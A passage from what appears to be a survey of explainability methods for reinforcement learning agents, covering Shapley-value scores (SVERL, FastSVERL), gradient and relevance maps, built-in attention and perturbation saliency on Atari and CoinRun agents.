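One could retrain the agent on each group of features, which answers the practical question of how well an agent could do with fewer sensors. This is impractical for more than a few features, since every group needs its own agent. Beechey and colleagues add that training may not converge when the agent can see only part of the state. Even when it does, the new agent solves a different problem and may act nothing like the original, especially if the original was not very good.

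A less demanding option is to replace the missing feature with a placeholder, such as a special "unknown" value. But an agent that never saw the placeholder in training has not learned to treat it as missing information. In 2022 Wäldchen, Pokutta and Huber avoided this problem by training a Connect Four agent with some features hidden. To keep training stable, they limited how many features they hid at once. As a result, the method could miss a feature whose importance shows only when most of the others are hidden, and the scores no longer satisfy the axioms.

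Marginal averaging fills in missing features with values from any state the agent visits. As with classifiers, a feature the policy never uses then scores zero, which is an advantage if the aim is to find out what the network computes. But the method can create states that don't exist. In the road-sign example, it would produce a sign with a right arrow and a distance of 2 miles. The description of Agent B doesn't determine what it would do there, because the arrow calls for a right turn and the distance calls for a left turn. A network would still output something, but Beechey and colleagues argue that its output for an impossible input has no clear meaning. They also doubt that scoring unused features at zero matters much, because neural networks tend to use every feature a little.

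Conditional averaging, which SVERL uses, averages only over states that the agent visits and that match the available features. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies that use only the features in $C$, the averaged policy has the lowest mean squared error in action probabilities relative to the original policy. Conditional averaging can be applied to an already trained agent, whether or not the agent performs well.

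As with classifiers, the objection to conditional averaging is that it can credit features the agent never uses. Agents A and B take the same action in both of the states they visit, so conditional averaging gives direction and distance 0.25 each for both agents, although Agent A ignores the distance. Marginal averaging would give 0.5 to direction and 0 to distance for Agent A, as in the hand calculation. Giving both agents the same scores seems a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know what would happen if the distances on the signs were wrong, because Agent B might then act differently while Agent A would drive on as before.

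Two later papers, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026), use the conditional version to account for correlations between features. Both calculate scores for the policy's output, so they explain its behaviour, not its performance. *ReShap* builds a simpler, readable policy that imitates the original. A network first condenses each state into a short list of features, which makes the calculation more manageable, but readers then need to know what the condensed features stand for.

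### Interpreting the scores

A correct score can still lead people to a wrong explanation. In a 4 by 4 version of Minesweeper with two mines, Beechey and colleagues found negative outcome scores for the two unopened squares that hid mines. They suspected that seeing a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. To check, they calculated behaviour scores for opening each square, which were positive. One move earlier, though, one of the mined squares did not have a negative outcome score. Seeing it as unopened also raised the chance that the agent would open it, but raised the chance of the best move much more.

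In their 2023 analysis of a taxi simulation, Beechey and colleagues reported that the taxi's $y$ coordinate contributed more to performance than its $x$ coordinate. They attributed this to $y$ keeping the taxi from trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place, which carries a large penalty. In their 2025 paper, they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two scores. They say the explanation was not entirely wrong, but considered only some of the groups of features that go into a Shapley value. Other users of the method could probably also find convincing reasons for a swapped result, since its designers did.

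Most of the evidence that the scores are meaningful comes from cases like these, where researchers compare the scores with their own understanding of a simple game. These cases are good evidence that the three targets differ, which follows from the arithmetic alone, but much weaker evidence that the scores would help someone understand an agent when nobody knows the right answer in advance.

### The cost of exact scores

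As with a classifier, the number of feature groups doubles with every added feature, and each value of $v(C)$ is an average over all the agent's states. The cost of explaining one state therefore grows as

$$2^{|F|} \times |\mathcal{S}|$$

where $|F|$ is the number of features and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states. The Minesweeper board has 16 features and about 175,000 states, which makes roughly 11 billion terms. Beechey and colleagues describe this as about the limit of what is feasible. For the Breakout agent of Mnih and colleagues, with its 28,224 features, the number of groups alone has 8,497 digits.

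Outcomes take the most computation to explain, because each $v_{\text{out}}(C)$ is the return of a different modified policy, and finding it is a small reinforcement learning problem. Explaining every state would require solving $2^{|F|} \times |\mathcal{S}|$ of these problems.

### Learning to approximate the scores

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, November 2025) introduced FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate Shapley values. It uses two networks to estimate the values for behaviour.

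The first network estimates the characteristic function. It receives a state with a random selection of features blanked out, and has to predict the agent's action probabilities in the full state. It cannot do so perfectly, because many states look the same once some features are missing. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average over those states, which is exactly $v_{\text{beh}}(C)$. (The blanks are placeholders, but the network that sees them has trained with them, and the agent itself never does.)

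The second network takes a state and an action and outputs a score $\hat{\phi}_i$ for every feature at once. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Bigl(v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat{\phi}_i\Bigr)^{2}\right]$$

over random states, actions and groups $C$. The scores of the features in a group should add up to the change that the group produces. No set of scores can usually achieve this for every group, but if one draws the groups with the right probabilities and requires the scores to add up correctly for the full set, the best compromise is the Shapley values. The network does not meet that last requirement by itself, so a final step shares any remaining difference equally among the features. After training, explaining a new state takes a single pass through the network.

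To explain outcomes, FastSVERL trains one more network to estimate the modified agent's return for any combination of state and feature group, replacing the huge number of separate learning problems with one. The network can learn from new runs of the modified agent or from the experience the original agent gathered in training. Reusing old experience was faster in the tests, but it works only if that experience covers the states the modified agent would reach.

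#### How accurate the estimates are

Beechey and Şimşek tested the approach mainly on Mastermind, a game in which a player tries to guess a secret code from clues about earlier guesses. In the smallest version, with 8 features and 53 states, they could calculate the exact scores for comparison. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour function, the outcome function and the outcome scores. An error of 0.01 would correspond to a typical mistake of about 0.1, which is small compared with a return of several points but not compared with a behaviour score of 0.25. A network that learned from another network's estimates was less accurate than one that learned from exact values, because errors build up.

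The scaling experiments used grids with different numbers of dimensions. The number of training updates needed to reach a fixed error grew roughly polynomially with the number of states. For a given number of states, adding features made little difference. This is the most encouraging result, because a large number of features makes the exact calculation impossible.

They then used versions of Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. Training converged after about 1.1 to 1.3 million updates for the behaviour function and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the scores, and the number of updates showed no upward trend as the game got larger. But nobody can calculate the exact scores at this size, so nobody can check how accurate the estimates are. The second network may have learned to reproduce the first network's mistakes.

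As a plausibility check, Beechey and Şimşek looked at one position from the largest version, in which the agent had made four guesses and was about to play the code CCCB. The estimated scores were high for the second, third and fourth guesses and neutral for the first. The first guess was still needed, although they call it redundant by that point, because the later three guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB, and only the clue for the first guess rules out CCBC. The neutral score could still be correct, because the agent chose its later guesses in light of that clue, and conditional averaging would then attribute the clue's contribution to those guesses. It could also be an error in the approximation. Without exact scores for comparison, a plausible explanation is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

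#### Old data and changing policies

The formulas require states sampled in proportion to how often the current policy visits them. Sometimes the only data available come from earlier policies, for instance when running the agent again would take too many resources. FastSVERL then weights each recorded step by $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\pi_t$ is the policy in use at the time, so a step counts for more if the current policy is more likely to take that action than the earlier one was. This weight is an approximation, because the correct one would compare how often the two policies visit the state, not how likely they are to take the action.

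In the small Mastermind game, the weights reduced the error, but not to the level of fresh data. In a gridworld test, the raw weights made the estimates worse than no weights. The weights helped only after the researchers rescaled them to add up to one within each batch.

An agent's policy also changes throughout training, so exact scores would be out of date after every update. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside the agent and varied how many updates the networks got for each update of the agent. With one or two, the error in the prediction scores jumped when the agent was improving fastest, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low. Following an agent's learning this way therefore takes many more updates to the explanation networks than to the agent, at least while the agent is changing rapidly.

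Leaving out the first network saved the most time. In place of that network's estimate of $v_{\text{beh}}(C)$, training uses the agent's action probability in a single random state that matches the features in $C$. Each such sample is a poor estimate, but the errors average out over training. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact values. It saved little time for outcomes, where estimating returns takes up most of the time.

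The shortcut needs recorded states that match exactly on the chosen features. These are easy to find in Mastermind, where a feature has only a few possible values, but a robot may never record the same joint angle twice. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that continuous states are a problem and suggest learning a model of which states the agent visits. They tested FastSVERL only on Mastermind and gridworlds, did not compare it with other methods, and ran no user studies. FastSVERL makes larger problems tractable, but it has not yet been shown to give accurate scores for an agent that plays from pixels.

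### Features that score zero, and behaviour over many episodes

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), who were outside the group that developed SVERL's outcome scores, point out in *BXRL* that the scores measure only how useful a feature is for making good decisions. A feature can have a large effect on what happens through the environment's dynamics and still score zero if the agent would act the same without it. In the grid where north is always best, for example, the $y$ coordinate determines whether the agent is one move from the goal or two, and hence whether its return is 9 or 8, yet its outcome score is 0.

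This follows from the definition, but it limits what one can conclude from a score of zero. If a car drives the same way in all weather but its return depends heavily on the weather, a low score for the weather does not mean that the weather is harmless. The prediction scores would show this dependence, so it is worth calculating both kinds of score.

Rachum and colleagues also note that the original paper tested exact solutions in small problems, not neural network policies, and that FastSVERL can handle larger problems only by introducing approximation error.

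Their main complaint, which applies to nearly all methods for explaining agents, is that the user can't pick out a recurring behavior and ask for an explanation of it. They sorted the papers in three earlier surveys by what each one explains, and found none that allowed this among 105 on single actions, 11 on trajectories, 192 on whole policies, and a few on an agent's goals or its learning. Their example is an imagined music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10 percent of all requests. Any single choice of the song may be unremarkable, but its frequency needs explaining, and no score for a single state would reveal that frequency.

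Their proposal is to express a habit as a behaviour measure, a function $m(\pi)$ that takes a policy and returns a number. For tailgating, it could be the average probability that a car does not slow down, taken over a fixed set of situations in which another car is close ahead:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_{\text{close}}}\left[1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid s)\right]$$

If $m(\pi)$ then replaced the return in SVERL's outcome formula, the Shapley values would measure each feature's contribution to the tailgating. The axioms would still hold, because they apply to any characteristic function.

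Rachum and colleagues compare this with similar changes to two other methods. One, by Hu and colleagues, traces an agent's tendencies to individual steps in its training data. With a behaviour measure, it could show which experiences led a car to tailgate, although it covers only one round of training at a time and misses effects on later rounds. The other, COUNTERPOL, searches for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its return to a chosen level. It could instead look for the smallest change that would reduce the tailgating, but it may find several equally small ones. Of the three, only the Shapley method divides the credit among features to produce relevance scores.

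They did not try any of these changes, so it is unknown how well they would work. Choosing the situations is also difficult. A measure of overtaking that tests whether a car pulls out 20 metres behind another would miss a car that always waits until 10 metres. A policy may also behave strangely in situations it never meets, which would distort the measure without affecting how the agent drives in practice.

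## Case studies using gradients, relevance propagation and built-in attention

Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for an agent that plays from pixels, so researchers who wanted to explain such agents mostly borrowed faster methods from work on image classifiers. The first methods they tried use the network's gradients.

### Gradient maps

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that splits each Q-value into two parts. One branch estimates the state value $V(s)$. The other estimates the advantage of each action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would get on average from that state. To see what each branch had learned, they calculated

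$$\left|\nabla_s \hat{V}(s)\right| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left|\nabla_s \hat{A}(s, a^*)\right|$$

where $a^*$ is the action with the highest estimated advantage. These are the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues with a value or an advantage in place of the class score. Papers on agents usually call them Jacobian maps, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives.

Wang and colleagues showed the maps for two frames of Enduro, a racing game. With no cars ahead, the value map was bright over the score and along the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage map was almost blank. With a car immediately in front, the advantage map was bright too. This difference makes sense because steering hardly matters on an empty road. But two frames only illustrate the idea, and the maps use absolute values, so they don't show whether changing a pixel would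 raise or lower the estimate.

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) made the same kind of map for the value estimates of a deep Q-network. One of their games was Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and surfaces for oxygen. In one frame the map was bright over a diver, and the agent shot at the diver. In another the map was bright over both a diver and an enemy, and in a third it was dark over the diver. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the agent sometimes mistook divers for enemies, the claim about a "misunderstood" diver that Atrey and colleagues later found hard to test. Evidence from outside the saliency maps better supported a weaker conclusion, that the agent had not learned what divers are for. Its value estimates did not rise when a diver was available or on board, and it never collected more than two divers,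 although the big reward requires six.

Zahavy and colleagues also found bright areas over the score in several games. The second screen of Breakout looks just like the first except for the score, and the best agents of the time stalled at about 450 points, roughly where the first screen ends. They suspected that the networks' estimates depended on the digits. They suggested testing this directly by training an agent without those pixels, but did not do so.

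Later researchers found Jacobian maps hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues called their quality generally poor because the tiny pixel change that would alter the output fastest may have no physical meaning. In Breakout, for example, the ball moves around the screen but never turns a shade greyer while staying in place. Following the gradient therefore tends to produce images that the game could not. Puri and colleagues added that the maps depend only on how the network behaves very close to the input, which makes them vulnerable to noise that people cannot see. Both groups proposed altering the image in more meaningful ways, such as by blurring part of it.

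### A memorised policy and some programming errors

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, defended gradient methods but found the plain gradient too noisy. They compared six methods on agents that played Breakout and Seaquest. The best was guided backpropagation, in which each neuron passes back only positive signals, and only if it was active in the forward pass. Its maps stayed steady from frame to frame and showed most of the objects in the game.

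One of Rosynski and colleagues' Seaquest agents scored well by staying at a fixed depth and shooting left or right at whatever appeared there. In its guided backpropagation map, a fish at that depth had strong gradients, while fish at other depths had hardly any. The researchers concluded that the agent had memorised a routine and would cope badly if the fish swam differently. The score alone would not have revealed this, though watching the submarine would have revealed some of it. The researchers did not test their prediction by changing the paths of the fish.

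The maps also showed gradients on the oxygen bar, although this agent had never learned to surface. A bright area can therefore mean that the network uses an object to estimate the return, even if the agent has not learned how to respond to it.

The programming errors they found are more convincing, because one can check them against the code. One agent scored 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest, about as much as a comparable agent without the errors, so its score did not reveal them. The gradients in its advantage branch looked normal, but those in its value branch were strong and chaotic. The researchers looked there and found a wrongly connected layer and an error in how the two branches were merged. Another agent failed to learn, and they found that only its first three layers were learning. The agent began to learn once they replaced the layers above those with a different type.

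Their results for Grad-CAM were less encouraging. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a convolutional layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the chosen output with respect to it, adds them up and keeps the positive part. Since the gradient is taken from one output, each action should have a different map. Rosynski and colleagues expected the map to highlight the fish that the agent was fleeing or chasing, but saw no relation between the map and the action taken. A variant of Grad-CAM did show recognisable objects after 325 episodes of training, whereas the scores showed no learning until about 1,500. The variant is therefore useful for checking early whether a network works at all, but not for explaining a decision.

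*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compared Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and a method that covers parts of the image, using agents that control two simulated robot arms. Grad-CAM's maps were not always clear, and covering parts of the image worked best, though this was a subjective judgement. Integrated Gradients gave better maps with the average input as the baseline than with a black image, so the choice of baseline matters for agents as it does for classifiers.

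Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation gives much the same map for a classifier when its learned weights are replaced by random ones, as if the method merely traced the edges in the picture. Rosynski and colleagues said that this did not seem to apply to agents. Their maps marked similar fish unequally, which is some evidence for their view, because a pure edge detector would mark them equally. But they never repeated the test with random weights, so their maps could still be a mixture of edges and what the agent had learned.

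### Layer-wise relevance propagation

To use LRP on an agent, one has to choose which output the relevance starts from. In a network that outputs Q-values, the Q-value of the action the agent takes is the closest equivalent of a class score. One can therefore set that output's relevance to its Q-value, set the relevance of the other outputs to zero and propagate backwards as usual. The pixel scores then add up to the Q-value.

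A Q-value depends much more on the state than on the action. Wang and colleagues measured this for an agent trained on Seaquest with a standard single-branch network, and found an average state value of about 15 but an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best Q-values. LRP would divide those 15 points among the pixels, but less than 0.3 percent of them would separate the chosen action from the runner-up. The map would mostly explain why the agent expects a high score, not why it moves left. LRP could instead start from the difference between the two Q-values, computed by an added final neuron that subtracts one from the other.

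*Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, by Huber, Schiller and André, presents the second adaptation, which changes how relevance spreads to make the maps less cluttered. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its three inputs contributed 4, 3 and 1. Ordinary LRP passes back 4, 3 and 1, while the selective version gives all 8 to the input that contributed most. The total stays the same, and the map shrinks to a few small areas that are easier to read. But the map no longer shows the other two inputs, even though the network used them, so it loses some of the detail that LRP was designed to preserve.

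Much of an Atari screen is black. A black pixel has the value zero, so it contributes nothing to the next layer, and the usual rules give it no relevance. Yet empty space, such as a gap in the bricks, can matter. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) therefore used a different rule in the lowest layer, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the pixel's brightness.

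More recent work uses LRP more for measurement than for producing pictures. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024) applies it in two passes. The first goes from the output to a late layer and finds the smallest set of neurons that together hold at least 90 percent of the relevance. The second starts from each of those neurons and measures how much of its relevance falls on an object such as the ball. This gives a number for each object, which researchers can track as the agent trains.

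*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that LRP maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than perturbation. It also says that saliency maps for agents have served mainly as an exploratory tool, much as Atrey and colleagues said six years earlier. In *Explainability of deep reinforcement learning algorithms in robotic domains* (2024), Taghian, Miwa and colleagues applied LRP to agents that control robots.

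### Attention built into the agent

Another approach is to build a network that produces a map whenever it acts. In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) did this with Rainbow, a strong deep Q-network, and called the result region-sensitive Rainbow. They added a module between the convolutional layers, which process the picture, and the fully connected layers, which compute the Q-values. The module learns a weight for each position and multiplies the features there by it, so positions with weights near zero have almost no effect on the Q-values.

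Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, placed a similar module in the same part of the network. Theirs does not force the weights to add up to one, and they found that the agent did worse overall when it did. They trained five agents per game for each design, and also retrained the module of Yang and colleagues with their own learning algorithm, PPO. The average scores were:

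| Game | No attention | Sparse version | Dense version | Module of Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 | 583 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 | 605 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 | 3,851 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 | 3,943 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 | 1,670 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 | 2,562 |

The sparse version keeps the standard convolutional layers, and the scores support the claim that it produces its maps without reducing performance. The scores vary too much to show that it plays better, with a standard deviation of 13,230 for Space Invaders. The module of Yang and colleagues scored low with PPO, but this is weak evidence of how it performs in Rainbow, for which they designed it.

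The sparse version's maps are coarse, however, because each position in the late layers covers a large patch of the screen. In the dense version each position covers a smaller patch, which makes the maps crisp but lowers the score in most games. Part of this drop comes from summing the features over all positions, which the dense version must do to fit in memory but which discards the locations of the ball and the paddle.

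*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) addresses this trade-off with two modules. One produces an attention mask for people to read, and the other re-encodes the features to help the agent learn. The tests used 57 Atari games and a version of Rainbow designed to learn from less data. The mask is meant to line up accurately with the objects on the screen, which the coarse maps of the sparse version do not.

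Nikulin and colleagues also compared their maps with recordings of where human players looked. No design was clearly best. They wrote that every model did better than random, but on a measure where zero is chance, the dense version averaged −0.14 in Ms. Pac-Man and −0.23 in Space Invaders. Even a close match would not show that a map is right, since an agent may rely on things that people ignore.

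#### An agent that sees only what it asks for

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, made the restriction much stricter. Their network first turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell $(i,j)$ has a key $K_{ij}$, which is used for matching, and a value $V_{ij}$, which holds the content. A memory network then sends out a query $q$, based on what happened up to the previous step, and receives an answer $a$:

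$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q \cdot K_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(q \cdot K_{i'j'})}, \qquad a = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} V_{ij}$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention map. There are four queries per step, and the part of the network that chooses actions receives no information from the screen except the four answers.

This restriction did not hurt overall performance. On a scale where a human player scores 100 percent, the median score over 57 games was 407 percent, compared with 285 percent for a network without attention. The effect differed greatly between games. In Seaquest the score rose from 9 to 547 percent, but in Chopper Command it fell from 5,885 to 12 percent. The queries seem to matter, since in a test on seven games, agents whose attention did not depend on memory did worse in all but Seaquest.

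In several games, Mott and colleagues saw what they called tripwires. In Breakout, the agent's attention narrowed to a spot on the ball's path, and the paddle moved when the ball crossed that spot. A perturbation map could easily miss this, because blurring an empty patch of black screen leaves it unchanged.

They checked their maps in two ways. First, they pasted a fish into the Seaquest picture at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The attention moved to the fish, and the agent turned and fired at it. The shot could not remove the fish, which was only pixels, so the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent was not just replaying a memorised routine, although it doesn't show that the map captured everything behind the decision. Second, they set all attention weights below a tenth of the largest to zero and ran the agent again on four games. The scores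 were broadly the same, so the agent did not depend on information from the areas with low weights.

#### Why attention is not the same as relevance

The second check does not show that every bright area mattered. The answer is a sum of weights times values, so a large weight on a small value contributes little. A cell with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09, while a cell with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5, although it looks much darker on the map. Later layers may also discard part of the answer.

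In the network of Mott and colleagues, each cell of the attention map draws on a patch of screen at least 20 pixels wide rather than a single pixel, and a recurrent layer mixes in neighbouring cells and earlier frames. Information that appears to come from one place may therefore have come from another place or an earlier frame. Yang and colleagues used gradients to trace their module's attention back to the pixels, which reintroduces the noise that built-in attention was meant to avoid.

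Nikulin and colleagues point out that in the extreme case where all the weights inside their module are zero, it outputs the same number, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, at every position. The map is then uniform, but the agent could still play well, because the later layers can do all the selecting. A uniform map would therefore not mean that every part of the screen was equally relevant. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that their maps don't necessarily show everything that contributed to a decision.

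### Understanding RL Vision

Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, went further than any of these studies in testing their interpretations of their maps. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the end. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin, so the state value is roughly the probability that it will complete the level.

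They did not score pixels. They scored the activity of a hidden layer, the third of five convolutional layers, whose channels turned out to respond to objects. If $a$ is the layer's activations for a given frame and $F$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a value estimate, the scores are

$$\phi = \left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha\right) \odot a$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. This is Integrated Gradients with the hidden layer as the input and zero activity as the baseline, so the scores add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. A positive score is good news for the agent and a negative score is bad news.

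The layer has 32 channels, too many to show at once. Hilton and colleagues compressed them into a few components and gave each one a colour. To find out what a component responded to, they searched a few thousand frames of play for the patches of screen that activated it most. One responded to buzzsaws, another to coins, and another to enemies moving left. They could then play back a run and see which objects raised or lowered the value at each step.

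#### Failures and false alarms

The trained agent failed fewer than 1 percent of levels, and Hilton and colleagues could usually work out why. In one failure, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent had no memory, so it acted as if the hidden buzzsaw were not there, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, the agent could not avoid it. In another, the agent pressed down to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy.

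They also searched for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the value estimate had predicted. In one case, the estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 percent, mainly because the agent's own crouching figure, in grey-blue against a mottled background, looked like a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

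Hilton and colleagues selected these cases by hand, and the explanations are still interpretations of an attribution map. Some scores were also puzzling. The buzzsaw component sometimes had a positive score right next to a negative one. They suggest this happens when two things usually appear together, such as the coin and the long wall at the end of each level. If seeing both should raise the value by 2 points, the network could give 1 point to each, or 3 to the coin and −1 to the wall, with almost the same result. In that case, a negative score for the wall would not mean that walls are bad.

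#### Testing the reading by editing the network

If the agent uses a component to detect buzzsaws, removing that component should make the agent run into buzzsaws without affecting its other abilities. Hilton and colleagues tested this by changing the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the component. They ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels without retraining it. The table gives the percentage of levels lost to each hazard.

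| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw component removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy component removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

The edits had the effects expected from the maps. The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies is probably not a separate effect, since enemies can change direction. This is much stronger evidence than was given for the claims that Atrey and colleagues collected.

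It also showed that the maps were incomplete. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent lost 32.20 percent of levels to them, far more than the 12.76 percent after the edit. The agent must also detect buzzsaws in ways that the component did not capture. Further rounds of editing could not make it more than about half blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities.

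#### Varied levels and readable features

When the researchers trained an agent on only 100 levels, most of the readable components disappeared. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the agent had memorised how many steps were left, and its components responded to irrelevant background objects. The researchers therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training situations are varied enough at the relevant level of detail.

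They trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's components were interpretable, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. The table gives averages for five of the seven numbers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Components judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
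| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the judgements of interpretability were rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 percent of the components interpretable and the other judged 8.75 percent. The researchers could sometimes guess from the value estimates how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

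If it is right, the choice of game strongly affects what these methods can find. Atari games repeat similar situations, so an agent can do well by memorising, like the Seaquest agent that stayed at one depth. Such an agent's maps may be hard to read because its network has few general features, in which case a better map would not help.

An experiment by Hilton and colleagues complicates this explanation. They tried to generate pictures that would strongly activate a chosen neuron, a method that works well for classifiers trained on ImageNet. For the CoinRun agent, it produced only clouds of colour in every layer except the first. Retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork, which made the game more visually varied, did not improve the pictures. They suspect that CoinRun can be solved with simple visual shortcuts however varied it looks. If so, visual variety would help only if the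 task required the agent to use it.

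## Case studies using altered inputs

Perturbation methods do not require access to the agent's network, unlike gradients, relevance propagation and built-in attention. They therefore work even for agents that have no usable gradient, such as a chess engine that searches through possible moves. Researchers have to decide what to change in the input and which outputs to compare, and the best-known methods for agents differ on both.

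### Blurring a patch of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues wanted to remove information from one spot on the screen without adding any. A grey square does not achieve this, because its colour and edges are new information. They blurred the spot instead. If $I_t$ is the frame at time $t$, the altered frame is

$$I'_t = I_t + M_{ij} \odot (B_t - I_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a width of 3 pixels and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ is a soft round spot of numbers between 0 and 1. It is highest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so the frame is blurred around that pixel and unchanged far away. When the spot covers the ball in Pong, the ball becomes a smudge and the network has less exact information about where it is.

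The agents were actor-critic networks, so each location gets one score for the policy and one for the estimated state value:

$$S_{\pi}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\|^2, \qquad S_{V}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V^{\pi}(I_{1:t}) - V^{\pi}(I'_{1:t})\right)^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame blurred. The list $\pi_u$ contains the logits, which the softmax function turns into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities. Both scores are squares, so they measure how much the output changed but not whether it rose or fell.

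The policy score is related to the gradient maps because it approximates the squared rate of change of the logits in one direction, from the original frame towards the blurred one. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that their maps are easier to read because the blur restricts the direction to a change that makes visual sense.

#### The number of passes

The network's input is 80 by 80 pixels, so blurring around every pixel would take 6,400 passes through the network for each frame. Greydanus and colleagues blurred around every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the resulting coarse map. That leaves 16 × 16 = 256 locations, and hence 256 passes on top of the one the agent needs to play. A single pass gives both the logits and the value, so the second map requires no more. Each recorded episode had 2,000 frames, which makes

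$$2{,}000 \times 256 = 512{,}000$$

extra passes per episode, compared with 12.8 million if they had blurred around every pixel.

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, timed the method on one graphics card with slightly larger frames. A map took about 23 seconds with a blur at every pixel and about 1 second with a blur at every fifth pixel. At those speeds, 2,000 frames would take nearly 13 hours with the first setting and about 33 minutes with the second. Both are acceptable for studying a recorded game but too slow for drawing the maps while the game runs at normal speed.

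#### Readings of three strong agents

In Pong, the agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top, but the maps suggested otherwise. As the ball approached, almost nothing was bright except the agent's own paddle, and after the winning shot the brightness was all around the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent are completely predictable, and that it would not cope well with a different opponent.

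The maps alone do not establish this conclusion. The network has a memory, and the blur affects only the latest frame, so the score measures what that frame adds to what the network has already stored. A ball moving in a straight line is predictable from a few earlier frames, whoever the opponent is. One would therefore expect a dark patch over the ball whether the agent had memorised a routine or worked out the ball's path. A match against a different opponent would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

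Greydanus and colleagues could not tell from watching the Space Invaders agent whether it was firing into dense groups of aliens or picking individual targets. A single alien became bright first in the policy map and then in the value map, and then the agent shot it. They took this as evidence that the agent was aiming at individual aliens. The order of events supports this interpretation, although the value map was also bright over an alien that the agent had just destroyed.

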